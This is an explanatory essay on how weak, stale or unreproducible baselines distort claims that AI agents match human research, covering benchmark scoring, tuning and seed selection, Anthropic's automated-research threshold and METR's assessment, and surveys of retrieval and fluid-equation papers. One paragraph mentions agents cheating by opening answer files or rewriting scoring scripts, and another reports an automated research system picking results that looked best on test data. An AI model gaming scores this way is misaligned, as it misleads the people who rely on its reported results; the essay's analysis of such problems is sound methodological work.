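# Unreliable baselines and the measurement of how far AI can automate research

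## What an AI agent's research is measured against

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop with tools, so that it can write code, run experiments and act on the results. Several research groups now test whether such agents can do machine-learning research, and they usually compare the results with what people have achieved. *AIRS-Bench* (Lupidi, Gauri and colleagues, 2026) set agents 20 tasks drawn from machine-learning papers and reported that agents exceeded "human SOTA" on four and fell short on the other sixteen. SOTA, short for state of the art, is the best result known for a given task, dataset and metric.

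"Human SOTA" is the score of a program that people wrote, not a measure of how well people do the task themselves. For example, one of the 20 tasks uses SICK, a dataset of sentence pairs, and asks the agent to write and train a program that predicts how closely the two sentences in a pair are related. The score to beat, which dates from 2024, is a correlation of 0.854 between a program's predictions and the ratings in the dataset. Researchers wrote a program that reached this score and published the result, and the makers of the test adopted it. A claim that an agent has beaten human SOTA therefore compares the agent's program with one written by people, and assumes that the people's score was the best that people had achieved.

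A test like this, called a benchmark, has fixed tasks and a fixed way of scoring them. The program learns from the training data, and the test data is held back to measure how well it handles examples it has not seen. Before training starts, somebody has to choose the hyperparameters, which are settings that training does not learn. One example is the learning rate, which controls how much the program changes at each correction. Searching for good hyperparameters is called tuning, and it takes a lot of computing time because each trial means training the program again. A method's tuning budget is the number of trials, or the amount of computing time, used to tune it.

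Chance also affects a method's score. A program starts from random values and usually processes its examples in random order. A number called the seed fixes those random choices, and the same method scores differently under different seeds. Researchers who propose a new method compare it with a baseline, an existing or simple method for the same job. Reproducing a result means obtaining it again, either from the original code and data or from the description in the paper.

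### Where the reference score comes from

Every claim that an agent has matched human research requires a reference score, the number the agent has to reach. These scores come from four sources, which reflect very different amounts of human effort.

AIRS-Bench measures agents against the best published scores, such as 0.854 for SICK. Each score is the reported state of the art, which is the best result that somebody has listed, but others who have tried the dataset may have done better.

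Other experiments give the agent a working program and ask for a better one. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists several, including Andrej Karpathy's Autoresearch, in which an agent repeatedly edits the training code of a small language model and tests each edit against a fixed objective. The agent's result is compared with the starting program's score. How impressive an improvement is depends on how hard the program's author tried to get a good score, and the author may have made little effort.

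A leaderboard of human contestants is more informative than a single top score because it shows the whole spread of scores. MLE-bench compares an agent's entries with those of human contestants in 75 past competitions on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning contests. Those contestants had only the methods of their time, so an older contest may be much easier to win with today's tools.

The remaining approach is to recruit people and give them a fixed time. RE-Bench does this by having agents and human experts work on seven research-engineering problems under time limits. The human comparator is the people whose performance serves as the reference. The term has to cover their hours, tools and instructions as well as their skill, because an expert with one afternoon sets a much lower bar than a field with five years.

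All four depend on a score that a program can compute, and much research has no such score. Kirgis and colleagues tried to test agents on research of that kind. They gave agents the central questions of two unpublished conference papers, with six days and $3,000 in model credits for each, and asked the papers' authors to grade the results. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both of the agents' papers, with overall marks of 2 and 1 out of 6. The test covered only two papers, the graders knew that an AI had written what they were reading, and the developers have since replaced the models that the agents ran on. Still, an agent might beat the reference score on every task in a benchmark and be poor at deciding which question to ask or when to abandon an approach.

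### Three faults in a reference score

Suppose a benchmark lists 85 as the state of the art on some task, and an agent scores 86. (The numbers here and in the next two examples are invented.) If the makers of the benchmark missed a paper from the year before that had already reached 88, the agent still trails human research by two points. The listed figure can also be wrong because someone copied it incorrectly or measured it on a different version of the test data, and such an error may raise the bar as easily as lower it. In each case, the method behind the listed score may be sound, and a search of the literature can find the error in the record.

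The reported score of a poorly tuned baseline may be accurate. Suppose a team tries 200 settings for its new method and scores 83. It runs the older method once, with settings copied from a paper about other data, and scores 80. Anybody who repeats that run will get 80 again. But if the team had also tried 200 settings for the older method, it would have reached 84. The four-point difference between 80 and 84 is the baseline gap, and it is larger than the three-point advance the team announced. A literature search won't reveal the gap, because nobody has published the 84, and finding it takes computing time. An agent given the older method as its starting program could gain the same four points by tuning the settings, without any new ideas.

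Some baselines are published results that nobody can reproduce. Suppose a paper reports a score of 90, but three other groups run its code on the same data and get 86, 86 and 87. The authors may have reported their luckiest seed, left a step out of the description, or had a bug in the scoring. An agent that scores 88 falls short of the published figure, although it beats all three reproductions. An unreproducible result like this makes the agent look worse than it is, whereas a stale record or an untuned baseline makes it look better.

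The results that agents produce are open to the same doubts. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) warns that a claim from such a system may rest on a weak baseline, a run that nobody can repeat, or a result picked afterwards from many attempts. Of the 24 automated research systems it examined, 83% had public code, but only 38% had public seeds or execution traces, which other groups would need to repeat a run. These problems also affect researchers who didn't develop the agents, because an agent's result can become a reference score for later work.

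Two better-known problems affect the agent's score rather than the reference score. Test-set contamination means that the language model's training data included the test answers or published solutions, so the model can recall what it should have to work out. Lupidi and colleagues name this among the main difficulties in evaluating research agents. Cheating means that the agent gets its score in a way the task does not allow, such as by opening the file with the answers or rewriting the scoring script to raise the score. Either problem makes the comparison misleading even if the reference score is flawless. Fresh test questions and a careful check of the agent's logs can help with these problems, but neither corrects a reference score that is too low.

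### Safety thresholds for AI-accelerated research

AI developers have begun to tie safety measures to how much research AI does. The clearest case is the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways Anthropic can meet the policy's threshold for automated research. The first is a model that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. The second is a doubling of the pace at which AI capabilities improve. Automated research, rather than more staff or computing power, must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must look likely to accelerate further. Anthropic's plans for when the threshold is met include recording all critical development activity and using AI to watch for security threats from insiders, human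 or AI.

Measuring whether the pace of progress has doubled requires a baseline. Anthropic compares the current pace with the pace it would expect without much help from AI, and with the fastest extended progress it saw before AI contributed much. Both baselines are rates of progress, not scores on a task.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) in November 2026, after eleven weeks of work with the company's data and about fifteen interviews with its staff. METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the plausible range as 1.3 to 3 times. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that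 METR attributes most of the current speed-up, perhaps 80%, to AI and is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it.

The public part of the case rests on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale. On that index, progress since October 2025 has run at about 1.9 times the earlier rate. Other analyses of the benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and the figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other developers. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a news summary of the assessment, gives two possible explanations for that drop. Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models, or the company's earlier figures may have been too low. If the second explanation is right, part of the apparent acceleration comes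 from a faulty baseline.

METR's companion study, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), shows how much this can matter. Anthropic had estimated in its August report that the acceleration was less than a factor of 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private version of that report, Zinner writes, and thought it plausible that the models of 15 July had already crossed the threshold, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not. With an estimate that close to 2, a small error in the earlier rate can change whether the threshold appears to have been crossed.

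Anthropic then made its own determination that it had met the threshold, which it stated in a 10 November amendment to its S-1, the registration document that a US company files before it sells shares to the public. It based this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models. The policy allows this, since the threshold applies if the company observes or expects the doubling. The rule is sensible because by the time a benchmark trend shows faster progress, the research behind it is already over. But Anthropic did not say in the filing which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when.

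METR compared Anthropic's pace with the company's earlier pace and drew on internal evidence about the causes. Anthropic relied largely on a forecast. Neither finding is therefore simply a comparison with published scores, and neither would follow from an agent beating the state of the art on four tasks out of twenty.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates part of that gap. (Cotra is at METR but did not work on the assessment.) Capabilities grow through more training compute and better algorithms. If the two used to contribute equally and compute keeps growing at its old pace, algorithms have to improve three times as fast for total progress to double. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and compute for experiments. If those matter about equally, labour has to speed up by the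 square of that figure, or roughly four to nine times. This last step relies on a very simple economic model, and other weights would give a different answer. The estimate is still a useful warning against treating a doubling of progress as a doubling of what each researcher gets done, or inferring either one from a benchmark.

Outsiders can check little of the evidence for these conclusions. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the material METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other developers. In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) also judged that a staff survey on model use offered little evidence about the overall level of risk, because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions. Public tests of agents are easier to check, because anyone can look up the reference score and its source.

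## How an error in the reference score changes the result

Suppose an agent scores 82 on a task with a reported reference of 80, and the method behind that reference would have reached 84 with proper tuning. The agent appears to lead by two points but really trails by two. The baseline gap of four points accounts for the difference. In general, the margin between an agent's score and a reported reference is the sum of four things:

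observed margin = margin over the tuned reference + baseline gap + selection effect + noise

In this example, 2 = −2 + 4 + 0 + 0. (The numbers in this and the other worked examples are invented.) Only the first term, −2, compares the agent's program with the best the older method can do. The selection effect, which is the upward bias from reporting the best of several noisy runs, adds to the margin when the agent had the extra runs and subtracts from it when the reference did. Noise is the remaining luck, which helps the agent about as often as it hurts.

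Researchers can estimate the noise by repeating runs. Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues did this on five tasks in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) and found that chance moved scores by about as much as a typical published improvement. Suppose each method's scores have a standard deviation of σ, which is roughly their typical distance from the average. In the standard test they describe, a difference between two averages of k runs each must exceed 1.645 × σ × √(2/k) before luck becomes an unlikely explanation. If σ is 1 point and each method gets one run, the threshold is 2.3 points, so the agent's two-point lead could be luck even if the reference were well tuned. With ten runs each, the threshold falls to 0.7 points.

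Extra runs help less if they all use the same settings. Researchers often tune a method once and then repeat it with different seeds, so any luck in the tuning affects every run. Bouthillier and colleagues show that if each run has variance σ² and the correlation between runs is ρ, the average of k runs has variance σ²/k + ρσ²(k − 1)/k. As k grows, the first term shrinks toward zero, but the second approaches ρσ². With σ at 1 and ρ at 0.5, the average of a hundred runs still has a standard deviation of 0.71.

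### The normalised score

A benchmark with many tasks can't simply average the raw scores, because one task may count correct answers and another may measure prediction error. The usual solution is to rescale each task:

normalised score = (agent − start) / (reference − start)

A score of 0 means the agent did no better than the starting point, and 1 means it matched the reference. With a starting score of 60, the agent in the example gets (82 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 1.10 against the reported reference, but (82 − 60) / (84 − 60) = 0.92 against the tuned one. Using the tuned reference therefore changes the conclusion from the agent beating human research to the agent falling short of it.

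The same four-point gap does more damage when the reference lies close to the start. The reported score is too high by a factor of 1 + gap / (reported reference − start), and the denominator of that fraction can be very small:

| Start | Score against the reported 80 | Score against the tuned 84 | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1.10 | 0.92 | 1.2 times |
| 70 | 1.20 | 0.86 | 1.4 times |
| 76 | 1.50 | 0.75 | 2 times |
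| 79 | 3.00 | 0.60 | 5 times |

The agent's program is equally good in every row. The starting point greatly affects how far the score exceeds 1, but not whether it does.

Published tasks differ just as widely. In *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines*, Ellington, Wang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5 write baselines for 36 prediction tasks from papers in leading science journals. On their scale, a trivial predictor, such as always guessing the average, scores 0 and the published deep-learning method scores 1. The median score was 0.955, and the baselines matched or beat the published method on 12 tasks. On one task, predicting how well substances dissolve, the trivial predictor's error was 1.10 and the published method's was 0.95. On another, predicting the energies of metal clusters, the two errors were 913 and 41. If better tuning had lowered each published method's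 error by 5%, a baseline that now scores 1 would score 0.76 on the first task and 0.998 on the second. Ellington and colleagues warn that the scores depend on the choice of trivial predictor.

Some benchmarks avoid the small denominator. *FML-bench* (2026) divides the agent's improvement by the difference between the metric's best and worst possible values. If the metric is accuracy, a four-point error in the baseline moves the score by at most 0.04, whatever the baseline is. *MLS-Bench* (2026) anchors its scale to baselines that its makers ran themselves, with the weakest at 0 and the strongest at 0.5. This guards against reference scores that nobody can reproduce, but the baselines may still be poorly tuned.

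Another option is to divide the agent's score by the reference and leave out the start, as Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) do in *ResearchGym*. This amounts to setting the start at 0, and it makes weak results look close to the reference. An agent that hands back a 60-point starting program unchanged gets 60/80, or 0.75. If the starting program scores 76, doing nothing earns 0.95. The baseline gap now seems to matter little, since the agent with 82 points gets 1.03 against the reported reference and 0.98 against the tuned one. But that is only because the ratio responds weakly to everything, including real progress. It also understates differences near the top of a scale. A program with 98% accuracy gets 0.99 against a reference of 99%, although it makes twice as many mistakes. (Lupidi and colleagues allow for this by taking the logarithm of the distance to a perfect score before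 they normalise.)

### Speed-up ratios

When the goal is a faster program, the natural measure is a ratio of running times, so a weak baseline multiplies the result. Suppose an agent cuts a program's running time from 100 minutes to 20, a speed-up of 5. If modest tuning would have cut the original to 40 minutes, the agent's own contribution is a speed-up of 2, and anybody could have gained the other factor of 2.5 by adjusting the settings. If tuning would have cut it to 15 minutes, the agent's program is slower than the tuned original.

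This happens with human inventions too. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) found in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* that adjusting the learning rate alone could double the speed of the usual baseline for training a small language model, as large a speedup as many newer training methods had claimed.

AI-written code for graphics chips (GPUs) is a more direct case, because developers usually report its quality as a speed-up over PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library. *KernelBench-Verified* (2026) traces most of the inflation in reported speed-ups to a mismatch in the baseline over TF32, a number format that trades some precision for speed. Timing errors can also distort reported speed-ups. In *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* (2026), 22 programs written by GPT-5.6 passed full verification, with a median speed-up of 1.235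 times. Three other claimed speed-ups did not hold up when the researchers timed them again under clean conditions. A baseline that takes 20% longer than it should would account for nearly all of the median gain.

### The best of several tries

The same mathematics describes tuning a method and rerunning an agent until it gets a good score, because both keep the best of several tries. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, start from the fact that the best of n independent tries is below some value only if all n are below it. If one try falls below that value with probability p, then all n do with probability pⁿ. From this they calculate the best score a method can expect to reach for any tuning budget up to the number of trials that its developers ran. (Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, later showed that the estimate tends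 to come out too low, and derived an unbiased version.)

Which method scores higher can depend on how many tuning trials each one gets. Dodge and colleagues compared logistic regression, a simple statistical method, with a neural network on grading the sentiment of sentences. Logistic regression scored higher when each method got fewer than about ten trials, and the neural network scored higher with more. They also re-tuned four published methods for deciding whether one sentence follows from another. With many trials, all four scored substantially higher than they had in the original paper.

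When the method with the larger tuning budget wins, the method, the budget or both may have produced the win. This is the problem when an agent runs hundreds of trials and beats a baseline that somebody tuned by hand. A win by the method with the smaller budget is safe, because more tuning would only increase its lead. Equalising the number of trials helps, but Dodge and colleagues doubt that any simple rule makes a comparison fair. People may have spent years learning which settings suit a popular method, and nobody knows how to count that experience. Whether a reference is "properly tuned" is therefore a matter of degree, and any estimate of the baseline gap should state the tuning budget behind it.

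Unlike better settings, a lucky seed is not a real improvement. Suppose an agent runs the same program ten times and the scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). Each run has a 93.3% chance of scoring less than 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. The chance that all ten do so is 0.933 to the tenth power, or almost exactly one half, so the best of ten has an even chance of exceeding 1.5 standard deviations. The effect grows slowly with more runs. On average, the best of two runs is 0.56 standard deviations above the mean, the best of ten is 1.54, and the best of twenty is 1.87.

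The agent also gains an advantage if its score is the best of ten runs and the reference comes from only one. If both programs are equally good, averaging 80 with a standard deviation of 1, the agent's best score will be 81.5 on average. It will also beat the reference ten times out of eleven, because each of the eleven runs is equally likely to be the highest and ten of them are the agent's. In the opening example, if the agent's 82 was the best of ten such runs, its typical score is only about 80.5. The sum then becomes 2 = −3.5 + 4 + 1.5, where the 1.5 comes from picking the best run, and the agent is 3.5 points behind, which is further than it seemed.

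In most searches, candidates' scores differ partly because of real differences and partly because of luck. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) shows how to separate the two. If the candidates' true quality has variance s² and the measurement error has variance e², then a share s²/(s² + e²) of the winner's apparent advantage over the average candidate is real, and the rest is due to measurement error. If true quality and error both have a standard deviation of 1 point, the top-scoring of ten candidates appears to be 2.2 points above average but is really 1.1 points above.

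Hu and Tang also measured the effect in language models that repeatedly rewrote their own instructions and kept the versions that scored better. When the models used 16 questions to choose between versions, the final score on those questions was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on held-out questions. With 256 questions, the difference was 1 to 5 points. These figures come from many rounds on the same questions, so they don't apply to an agent that makes one choice. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) likewise found a consistent upward bias when researchers tuned a system and then reported the score they had used to choose the winner.

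An agent can make thousands of attempts without biasing its reported score if it chooses between them on one set of data and is scored on another. Not all systems do this. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) reports 200 trials in which an automated research system called Agent Laboratory chose between candidate results, and the system tended to pick whichever looked best on the test data. Developers also introduce this bias when they run the whole agent several times and publish the top result. Garikaparthi and colleagues report the average next to the best run, so readers can see how much picking the best run raises the score.

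### When the reference is too high

The best-of-ten calculation also applies to the reference score. If a team publishes the best of ten runs of a method that averages 84 with a standard deviation of 1, the published score will be about 85.5. If an agent's program averages 85, it is a point better than the human method but will usually appear worse.

A leak has a similar effect. Suppose the reference program's training data included the test answers, and it scored 90 instead of the 84 it would have scored without them. An agent that starts at 60 and reaches 86 without leaked answers gets a normalised score of 26/30, or 0.87. With a reference score of 84, it would get 26/24, or 1.08. In the sum at the start of this section, the leak acts as a baseline gap of −6.

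Any "best published result" carries some of this risk, since it is the highest of many noisy scores. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the first-place scores on 14 language model leaderboards were inflated by 0.09 to 3.86 percentage points. On SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 software tasks, two of the 173 entries shared the lead with 79.2%, and the correction lowered that to 78.3%. The top score on that leaderboard rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those rises were smaller than this 0.9-point correction.

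Xu and colleagues measured the luck that comes from the choice of test tasks, which may happen to suit one model. Rerunning the winner on the same 500 tasks would not reveal this luck, but using more tasks would reduce it. Their estimate assumes that the tasks are drawn independently from one large pool. No real benchmark quite meets that assumption, but they got broadly similar corrections for SWE-bench when they relaxed it.

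### Averaging over many tasks

Averaging over more tasks reduces random error but doesn't remove a bias in the reference scores. If luck moves the margin on each task by about 1 point, it moves the average of 20 tasks by only 0.22. But suppose the references are also too low by 3 points on average, and the agent really trails the tuned methods by 2. The benchmark will show the agent ahead by 1 point, more than four times the remaining noise. With more tasks, the noise would shrink further and this wrong result would look more certain.

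Normalised scores can make this worse, because a single task with a narrow range between the starting and reference scores may dominate the average. For example, an agent might score 0.5 and 0.6 on two tasks and 3.0 on a third, where the starting score is 79 and the reported reference score is 80. Its average is 1.37, apparently well above human research. If tuning raised the third reference score to 84, the agent's score on that task would fall to 0.6 and its average to 0.57.

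Errors in reference scores may not cancel out, since that would require them to raise scores about as often as they lower them, and by similar amounts. A team has a strong incentive to tune its own method but little incentive to tune the one it hopes to beat, and an outdated list of best results can only be too low. Lucky seeds and leaks can make a reference too high, but nothing ensures that they offset the errors that lower it. Which kind of error dominates may vary by field and has to be measured.

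Rerunning the reference removes part of the problem. For tasks that involve training, *AI4AI-Bench* (2026) runs the original code on the same hardware as the agent's version, with the same twelve-hour limit and scoring program. The reference score therefore can't come from a lucky run in another laboratory or from a different test set. But the benchmark runs the original code unchanged, so if its developers chose poor settings, the baseline gap remains.

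## Surveys of reported scores over time: document retrieval

A survey of published scores can show how common weak baselines are in a field. If each new method improves on the best earlier one, scores on a given dataset should rise over the years. Document retrieval suits such a survey because its researchers have tested their methods on shared datasets since the early 1990s.

The task is to rank a large set of documents, such as newspaper articles, so that the ones relevant to a query come first. Most of the shared data comes from the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a yearly evaluation that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology organises. A TREC test collection consists of documents, queries, and human judgements of which documents are relevant to each query. Research groups submit their rankings, known as runs, and the organisers score them, so later users of the collection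 can look up the scores of the best and median runs.

The usual measure is average precision. Each relevant document gets a score, which is the share of relevant documents in the ranking down to that point, or zero if the system missed it. Average precision is the mean of these scores. If a query has three relevant documents, and a system ranks one first, another third, and misses the last, its average precision is (1 + 2/3 + 0)/3, or 0.56. Papers report the mean over all the queries in a collection.

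### A decade without an upward trend

*Improvements that don't add up* (Armstrong, Moffat and colleagues, 2009) surveys papers from two leading conferences, SIGIR from 1998 to 2008 and CIKM from 2004 to 2008. It records the scores of each paper's baseline and new method, and compares both with the original TREC runs. *Relative Significance is Insufficient*, a shorter workshop paper from the same year by Armstrong, Zobel and colleagues, counts 108 papers with usable scores, of which 90 were mainly about improving rankings.

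The scores on the standard collections showed no upward trend. Baselines were often below the median of the original TREC runs, and only three papers reported any score above the best automatic run. Terrier, a free search system released in 2005, scored 0.248 on the TREC 7 collection, higher than all but four of the results published since then. Scores on one web search task from TREC 2003 did rise, so the method could detect progress.

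Many of the papers reported statistically significant gains, and those gains may well have been real. But a significance test measures only whether chance could easily explain a gain over the baseline, not how good the baseline is. In a hypothetical field where twenty teams each raise a baseline of 0.20 to 0.22, there would be twenty significant improvements and a best score of 0.22. In the real data, a paper's final score depended more on its baseline than on its year of publication.

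This was easy to miss because most researchers reported only their own experiments. The 108 papers also used 83 different versions of the test collections, made by cutting up or combining 11 originals, so few of their scores were directly comparable.

Armstrong, Moffat and Webber also found no overall improvement from year to year in the TREC runs themselves, in either the median or the top submissions. Raw scores from different collections can't be compared directly, since a score of 0.25 may be harder to reach on one collection than 0.30 on another. They therefore ran five public search systems, in seventeen configurations, on nine collections from 1994 to 2005 and used the results as a common baseline.

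Other researchers often overstate this work by citing it as proof that retrieval stood still. Kharazmi, Scholer and colleagues (2016), in *Examining Additivity and Weak Baselines*, point out that a TREC query has a short title, a description and a longer narrative. The best TREC runs commonly used all three, whereas many later papers used only the title, so those papers were being compared with a score achieved using more information. When Kharazmi and colleagues redrew the plots with title-only results, later papers had beaten the best title-only TREC score more than once on every collection shown, and on two collections most papers had. Many baselines were still weak, but some of the apparent stagnation came from a reference score that was too high for title-only retrieval.

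### Does the gain survive a stronger baseline?

A weak baseline would do little harm if a technique that improves it also improved a strong one. Researchers call such a gain additive. Gains can fail to add up when two techniques use the same information. For example, adding related words to a query may greatly help a plain keyword search but do little for a system that already adds such words in another way.

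Armstrong and colleagues tested whether the gains from standard techniques were additive in a single search engine and found that they were on average, though not always. Kharazmi and colleagues got a much worse result with newer techniques. They took 71 runs from the TREC Web Track, grouped them by score into weak, medium and strong, and applied nine versions of search result diversification, which reorders results so that the top ones cover several aspects of a query.

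The most successful version significantly improved 18 of the 19 weak runs, 29 of the 42 medium ones and 3 of the 10 strong ones. It needed an official list of the aspects of each query, which a real search engine wouldn't have. Seven of the nine versions improved none of the strong runs, and one of those seven made 8 of the 10 significantly worse. A technique for searching short social media posts showed the same pattern on 30 other runs.

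Kharazmi and colleagues tested whether the strong runs had room to improve by using the relevance judgements to put each run's top 100 documents in the best possible order. On average this scored 24% higher than the diversified runs, and the strong runs had room to improve as well. Several weak baselines could not replace a strong one. A technique that improved at least three quarters of the weak runs was unlikely to harm a strong run, but the weak runs could not be used to predict whether it would improve one.

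They examined current practice less thoroughly. They found seven SIGIR papers from 2010 to 2012 that proposed diversification methods and tested them on this data. By the same grading, 44% of the baselines in those papers were weak, 56% were medium and none were strong.

### Neural ranking and a tuned keyword search

By 2018 many researchers were ranking documents with neural networks, hoping to match queries to documents by meaning even when the two shared few words. In *The Neural Hype and Comparisons Against Weak Baselines*, Lin (2018) doubted that these models were better than older methods unless they were trained on huge logs of user behaviour. Lin compared the results of two recent neural papers, which the essay does not name, with those of a carefully tuned keyword search.

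Both papers had used Robust04, a collection of news articles from the TREC 2004 Robust Track. Lin's search combined two old techniques, BM25 and RM3. BM25 scores a document by how often the query words occur in it, with more weight for rare words and an adjustment for the document's length. RM3 then takes the top results, adds characteristic words from them to the query, and searches again.

The best neural model in one of the papers scored 0.2971, against 0.2865 for the paper's own version of RM3. Lin's version reached 0.2973, partly because it used BM25 for the initial search. The baseline gap was therefore about 0.011, as large as the advance the paper had announced. In the other paper the best neural model scored 0.272, and Lin's search reached 0.299. (That paper's main experiments were on different data, as Lin acknowledges.)

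Lin tried 760 combinations of settings for BM25 and 27,500 for RM3, choosing the settings on some of the queries and measuring the score on others. The neural models, which take a lot of compute to train, probably had far fewer trials. We can't tell from this how well they would have done with more tuning, but the comparison does show that the advantage in the first paper depended on an under-tuned baseline.

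Lin suspects that the main cause is a lack of effort on baselines, and notes that a team that holds itself to a higher standard will publish less than its rivals. Armstrong and colleagues built a public database of results to make comparisons easier, but it never caught on. Lin proposes that conference organisers ban weak baselines.

Two papers can't show how common the problem is, so Yang, Lu, Lin and colleagues (2019) searched eleven journals and conferences for every paper from 2005 to 2018 that reported results on Robust04. *Critically Examining the "Neural Hype"* found 109 papers with a usable average precision, 18 of them on neural methods. The median TREC run had scored 0.258 and the best 0.333.

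| | All 109 papers | The 18 neural papers |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline below the median TREC run | 36 (33%) | 8 (44%) |
| Best result below the median TREC run | 25 (23%) | 4 (22%) |
| Best result below RM3 with default settings | 65 (60%) | 12 (67%) |
| Best result above the best TREC run | 6 (6%) | 0 |

The highest score, 0.3686, dated from 2009. Some of the papers were about speed or other matters rather than improving the rankings, so the table somewhat overstates how often researchers tried and failed to improve them.

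An AI agent that only ran RM3 with its default settings would have beaten a reference score taken from most of these papers but fallen far short of the 2009 record.

Yang and colleagues also tested additivity. They took five neural models from a public software library and used each to re-rank the results of a tuned RM3 search, scoring each document by a weighted average of the two systems' scores. The tuned search alone reached 0.3033, a higher score than 86 of the 109 papers reported. With four of the models, the result was between 0.2995 and 0.3051, differences that chance could explain. The fifth, DRMM, raised it to 0.3152, a gain that was significant (p = 0.0032) and remained so after a correction for testing several models.

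DRMM's developers had reported a score of 0.279, against 0.255 for plain BM25. Its gain over the stronger baseline was 0.012, half as large. Yang and colleagues note that their results apply only to that library's versions of the models, and that 249 training queries may be too few for models that try to match meaning. Whether gains add up may also depend on tuning. They cite a 2017 study by Akcay and colleagues, which found that gains from diversification did add up once the parameters were better tuned.

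### Lin's recantation

Lin changed position within a year. In October 2018 Google released BERT, a language model that learns from large amounts of ordinary text before it is trained for a particular task. In January 2019 Nogueira and Cho applied it to MS MARCO, which tests how well systems rank short passages from web pages in response to questions from users of the Bing search engine.

Systems there are scored by the reciprocal rank of the first relevant passage, which is 1 if that passage comes first, 1/2 if it comes second, and 0 if it is not in the top ten. *Pretrained Transformers for Text Ranking* (Lin, Nogueira and Yates, 2020) gives the scores from the public leaderboard. Microsoft's BM25 baseline scored 0.165, and the best entry on 2 January scored 0.281. Five days later, BERT scored 0.359.

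A weak baseline can't easily explain that jump, because BERT beat the best entry on an open leaderboard by more than a quarter. At least two other teams confirmed the result within weeks. In the 2019 TREC evaluation, BERT-based systems from different groups also did much better than earlier neural models.

In *The neural hype, justified!* (2021), Lin retracted earlier views, now calling them "heretical beliefs". The retraction ran in the December 2019 issue of the newsletter that had carried the first essay. According to Keyaki's Japanese commentary, *Neural Networks in the Information Retrieval Community* (2022), Lin accepted that BERT and related models had substantially improved retrieval, and thanked Google for releasing its code and trained models.

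Rau and Kamps (2022) caution in *How Different are Pre-trained Transformers for Text Ranking?* that the evidence for large gains comes mainly from MS MARCO and the TREC track built on it, which have a very particular setup. Robust04 provides some evidence too. On a measure of the top 20 results, Yang and colleagues' tuned keyword search scored 0.451 and DRMM raised it to 0.472, while a BERT-based system by MacAvaney and colleagues reached 0.538. These scores come from separate papers, but the BERT-based system's gain over the keyword search is much larger than that of any of the five older models.

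In 2020, after Lin's recantation, Yates and colleagues repeated the comparison with more of the older models and entirely new code, and most still could not beat the keyword search. Lin had been right about the papers of 2018, and weak baselines had hidden a lack of progress for years. Real progress still came a few months later, so those papers were a poor guide to how neural networks would perform.

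### Machine learning for fluid equations

Physics has a similar problem, with much larger errors. Engineers predict how air or water will flow by solving partial differential equations, which describe how quantities such as pressure and velocity change across space and time. Computers solve these equations approximately, usually on a grid. A finer grid gives a more accurate answer but takes longer. Many researchers have trained neural networks to produce the answers faster.

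McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, searched for every article that used a machine learning method to solve a fluid-related equation and compared the method's speed with that of a standard one. They found 82 articles, of which 76 claimed to beat the standard method. By their assessment, 60 of those 76 (79%) used a weak baseline, 14 used a strong one, and the other two were doubtful.

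McGreivy and Hakim required a fair comparison to match the methods on either accuracy or running time, and to use a standard method that is efficient for the equation being solved. Researchers often broke the first rule by timing a fairly rough neural network against the very precise solver that had produced its training data. The solver would also run much faster on a coarser grid, so, as McGreivy and Hakim remark, this kind of comparison could show a large speedup between two runs of the same method.

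The comparisons from ten articles were re-run with stronger baselines. In nine of the ten, the stronger baseline was at least a hundred times faster than the one in the article, and in seven it beat the neural network. One network that its developers had reported as 12 times faster than the standard method turned out to be 35 to 500 times slower.

The ten were mostly well-known articles on simple one- and two-dimensional problems, so they are not a random sample. For the other articles, the verdict depends on the two authors' judgement of what counts as an efficient method. They gave an article the benefit of the doubt when they were unsure, so 79% is a fairly cautious figure. The figure covers only articles available by April 2023.

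McGreivy and Hakim also looked for reporting bias, the tendency to publish good results and leave out bad ones. Of 232 abstracts that mentioned experimental results, 220 gave only positive ones, 12 gave both kinds, and none gave only negative ones. These counts could in principle arise because the methods nearly always work, so they devised a better test.

Physics-informed neural networks, a popular technique that the main survey left out, are known to be slower than standard solvers at this job. If researchers reported speed regardless of the outcome, articles about these networks would mention it about as often as the surveyed articles do. But 61 of the 76 articles that claimed a win on speed or cost said so in the abstract, while only 5 of 60 randomly chosen articles on physics-informed neural networks reported their relative speed in the abstract, and only 7 reported it anywhere. McGreivy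 and Hakim call this evidence, not proof, because something else might explain the difference, though they could not say what.

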